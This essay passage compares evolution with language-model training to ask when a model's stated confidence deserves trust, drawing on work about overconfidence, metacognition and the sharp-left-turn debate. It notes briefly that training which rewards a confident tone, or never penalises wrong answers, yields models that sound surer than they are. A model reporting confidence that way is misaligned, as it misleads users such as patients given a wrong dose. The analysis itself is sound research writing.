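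In a more realistic version of the model, where errors vary in size, selection favors overconfidence when r/c exceeds about 0.7 and underconfidence when it is lower. Unbiased self-assessment survives only exactly at that threshold, which falls to 0.45 if conflict harms winners only a fifth as much as losers. The bias also grows with uncertainty, so the model predicts the largest errors in unfamiliar situations, where an accurate sense of one's limits would be most useful. These results don't depend on bluffing, because rivals in the model can't see how confident an individual is.

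Johnson and Fowler's result concerns strength in contests, not knowledge of facts. An animal that forages alone has no rival whose hesitation it can exploit. They also cite a review by Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett, which found only one convincing case of false beliefs that help those who hold them, namely people's inflated views of themselves. Selection may well have favoured accuracy in many other matters.

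The bias also has a limited effect. An overconfident individual in this model adds the same amount to every estimate of its own strength, so it still ranks its chances in different contests the way an unbiased one would. In the terms used for language models, selection has harmed its calibration but not its discrimination. So even where the prize is large, evolution gives some reason to expect a useful ranking, though not to take "I'm sure to win" at face value. Benchmarks that don't penalise wrong answers create an extreme version of the same incentive to be overconfident.

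### What people learn from one another

The argument from evolution also assumes that genes account for people's ability to say how sure they are. *Knowing Ourselves Together* (Heyes, Bang and colleagues, 2020) proposes that much of this ability comes from culture.

Heyes and colleagues distinguish automatic from explicit metacognition, or monitoring of one's own thinking. Automatic metacognition makes skilled typists slow down very slightly after a mistake, while explicit metacognition lets a typist tell someone that she has made one. Infants may inherit a basic form of the automatic kind. The explicit kind is the closer human counterpart of a model's confidence statement. It involves three skills that Heyes and colleagues think people learn from others: distinguishing uncertainty from other feelings such as fear, working out what the feeling indicates, and expressing it in terms that others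 understand.

Experiments show that people can relearn what their feelings of confidence mean. A statement that is easy to read usually seems more likely to be true. But people who were given easy-to-read false statements and hard-to-read true ones began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. In another experiment, feedback on people's confidence in a visual task also improved their calibration in a memory task. Without such correction, the feelings can mislead. When researchers brightened the photographs in a test of eyewitness memory, people recognised faces less accurately but felt more confident.

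People also have to learn how to express confidence. If one person uses "sure" for an 85% chance and another for 75%, they will misunderstand each other. In laboratory studies, groups that had to decide together quickly developed a common way to express confidence, and those that coordinated better made more accurate decisions. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) had earlier proposed, in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, that explicit metacognition serves mainly to let people share such information.

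Heyes and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis. They find good evidence that people learn these skills from others, but less evidence for their stronger claim that cultural selection made the skills accurate. Learning from others doesn't ensure accuracy. Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, warns that people's reports on their own intentions can be very inaccurate. However, people detect faint signals better when they discuss what they see with others, even when nobody tells them who was right.

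If the hypothesis is correct, a person who says "I'm fairly sure" deserves trust largely because parents, teachers and colleagues have corrected her for years. The corresponding stage for a language model is post-training. This is encouraging for developers who want to teach models to report their confidence, but it gives no reason to think that a model has the skill before someone teaches it.

### Two similar equations

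Mathematically, natural selection and training do resemble each other. Biologists describe the change in a population's average traits over one generation with an equation that Russell Lande published in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here z̄ is the list of average traits and β is the selection gradient, which measures how much fitness rises with a small increase in each trait. G is a table of heritable variation. It records how much each trait varies and which traits vary together. The basic rule of gradient descent is

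Δθ = −η∇L,

where θ is the list of a model's parameters, L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model is doing), ∇L is the slope of the loss for each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. Both rules multiply a slope by something that determines how far to move.

The resemblance goes quite deep. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent". He proves that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a sample of the data at each step, can serve as a faithful simulation of evolution in an asexual population once one adds the right kind of random drift. Adam, a popular refinement that carries over part of its earlier movement, qualifies only after a change to that feature. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits natural selection, Bayesian updating and most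 learning algorithms into one formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force *f* pushes towards better performance, M rescales the movement, *b* covers influences such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In evolution, Lande's G corresponds to M.

But the formula's generality limits what we can conclude from it. Frank derives it from the Price equation, which only divides a change in an average into parts, and he writes that the formula is not an empirical hypothesis. Evolution and AI training can both satisfy it, but they need not be alike in other ways.

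What the two processes produce depends on the terms in the equations. Suppose a population varies in two heritable traits, the accuracy of its members' sense of certainty and their boldness. Each has a variance of 0.5, and bolder animals tend to be less accurate, with a covariance of −0.2. If selection favours boldness alone, β is 0 for accuracy and 1 for boldness, and one generation brings

change in accuracy = 0.5 × 0 + (−0.2) × 1 = −0.2
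change in boldness = (−0.2) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Accuracy falls although nothing selects against it. If the animals were all equally accurate, even strong selection for accuracy would have no immediate effect.

Plain gradient descent has no such table, and it can adjust any parameter whether or not variants of it already exist. But side effects of this sort still occur in training, because the same parameters influence both a model's answers and how sure it sounds. For example, Damani and colleagues' reward for correctness alone made stated confidence uninformative. In both equations, accurate confidence has a direct effect only through the slope, where it contributes nothing unless it raises fitness or reduces the loss.

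### Differences that affect trust

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training with evolution in order to argue that developers won't reliably get the AI they intend. But they concede large differences between the two in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The most important difference they know of is capacity. Natural selection has to fit everything it preserves into a genome of about 750 megabytes and can add only a handful of bits per generation, while gradient descent directly adjusts billions or trillions of parameters with every batch of text.

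They use this difference to explain human honesty. A genome is too small to encode complete instructions for lying, and people needed to look honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. Genes that made people genuinely care about honesty were a compact solution. Gradient descent can store a huge number of separate conversational patterns in a model, so compact solutions are less necessary.

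If they are right, the same reasoning applies to confidence. A genome has limited room, so it would favour one general link between feeling unsure and acting unsure. A large network can instead store how sure to sound for each familiar type of question, and those patterns may give no guidance on an unfamiliar one. Reports therefore deserve less trust outside the areas that training covered. Models may still learn a general signal, however. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma responded to unknown names in every category tested, although the network had room for a separate solution for each.

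Another difference is that developers grade the report itself. Natural selection tests an animal's sense of certainty mainly through what the animal does. For example, an animal that feels sure it can jump a stream will try, and will either get across or fall in. Post-training can reward the sentence "I'm sure" directly, so it can change what a model says without changing the signal behind it. This makes reports more trustworthy if developers grade them against outcomes, and less trustworthy if they reward a confident tone. The same is partly true of human reports, because listeners judge them too. Heyes and colleagues mention that jurors consider how well a witness's confidence has matched her accuracy.

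Models also learned to talk about certainty from human text, so they can describe doubts without having any. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, one doesn't have to become drunk to predict what drunk people will say. No animal acquired its sense of certainty this way, so a fluent, plausible report from a model is weaker evidence than similar behaviour in an animal. One advantage of learning from human text is that it gives models a vocabulary of confidence that people already understand.

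Animals and models also differ in who is harmed by their errors. The animal on the ice is harmed by its own mistake, but if a model confidently states a wrong dose of medicine, the patient is harmed. By default, this lowers trust. Developers can change it during training by subtracting points for confident errors. Lost points can shape behaviour just as lost offspring do, and the model doesn't have to suffer. Bickhard would object that something outside the model still detects the error, but a penalty can improve the reports whether or not he is right about that.

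The objective of training also changes between stages, whereas evolution always selects for reproductive success, even as the environment changes. A model is trained first to predict text, then to please raters, and often then to pass automatic checks. A mechanism favoured in one stage can survive into the next and produce different reports there, as the mechanism behind Llama's stated confidence apparently did in Miao and Ungar's tests. Test results from an earlier stage are therefore less trustworthy after a later one. Unlike evolution, however, training can include a final stage that rewards calibration, which could repair what earlier stages damaged.

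The last difference favours models, because researchers can rerun their training with changes, as Damani and colleagues did with a different reward and Cacioli did with shuffled confidence levels. Nobody can rerun evolution with smaller prizes to see whether people become less overconfident. Yudkowsky and Soares think that evolution would almost certainly produce something different if it ran again from the level of jellyfish.

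Researchers can also measure the reports' accuracy directly. Checking about 865 answers with a stated confidence of 90% is enough to estimate, to within about two percentage points, how often such answers are right, provided that the questions resemble the ones users will ask. This raises trust more than any argument about origins could. The same record would justify the same trust in Swampman, a being formed by chance, because the evidence doesn't depend on how the system arose.

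### Human learning and breeding as closer comparisons

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that evolution works on two levels, learning within a lifetime and selection across generations. Nearly everything an animal learns disappears when it dies. By Pope's conservative estimate, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, after which natural selection makes one small change to the balance of genes. Developers instead train a model by adjusting the same network that will later answer the questions.

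Pope argues against the prediction that AI capabilities will suddenly outpace attempts to control them, as human capabilities outpaced anything that genes could track. But his rule is more general than that. A result of evolution is no evidence about AI if AI development lacks the mechanism that produced it. He considers learning within a human lifetime more informative, and current experiments on AI more informative still.

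This rule counts against the argument for trusting models' confidence as much as against the predictions Pope had in mind. Evolution produced brains that can learn from correction when to be 70% sure of a birthday, but it did not teach them this directly. This agrees with what Heyes and colleagues propose about explicit metacognition. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Pope about how much evolution reveals about the dangers of AI, but they too warn against expecting gradient descent to reproduce evolution's welcome results. Both sides therefore reject the inference that the argument for trust requires, that training will produce a sound sense of certainty because evolution did.

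Selective breeding is a closer comparison than natural selection, because people choose what to reward. Boudry and Friederich make this comparison in *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition would subject AI systems to natural selection and make them selfish. They accept that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, which are variation, differences in success and inheritance. But it differs from typical cases because engineers borrow features across lineages, make large changes at once and partly foresee the effects. They liken AI development to domestication, in which people can favour traits such as docility, but add that the comparison would no longer hold if AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision.

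The comparison with breeding wasn't made about confidence reports, but it suggests where they go wrong. A breeder can select only for what she can observe. If she wants calm dogs and keeps the ones that stand quietly at shows, she will get dogs that stand quietly at shows, and some of them may bite at home. In the same way, a developer who rewards answers that sound suitably confident will get answers that sound that way. A developer who records which answers were right can reward something closer to accuracy. Breeding is still slower and clumsier than gradient descent, because a breeder has to wait for a suitable variant to be born.

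Selection, breeding and training each strengthen what they reward, so they make confidence more accurate only as far as accuracy affects the reward. An animal that forages alone and suffers for every misjudgement should develop a fairly accurate sense of what it knows, and so should a model that loses points in proportion to the squared error of each percentage it states. An animal whose rivals hesitate over a large prize should become overconfident, as should a model that gains points for right answers and loses none for wrong ones. These predictions follow from the payoffs, so anyone who knows how developers scored a model's confidence can make the predictions about models without mentioning evolution.
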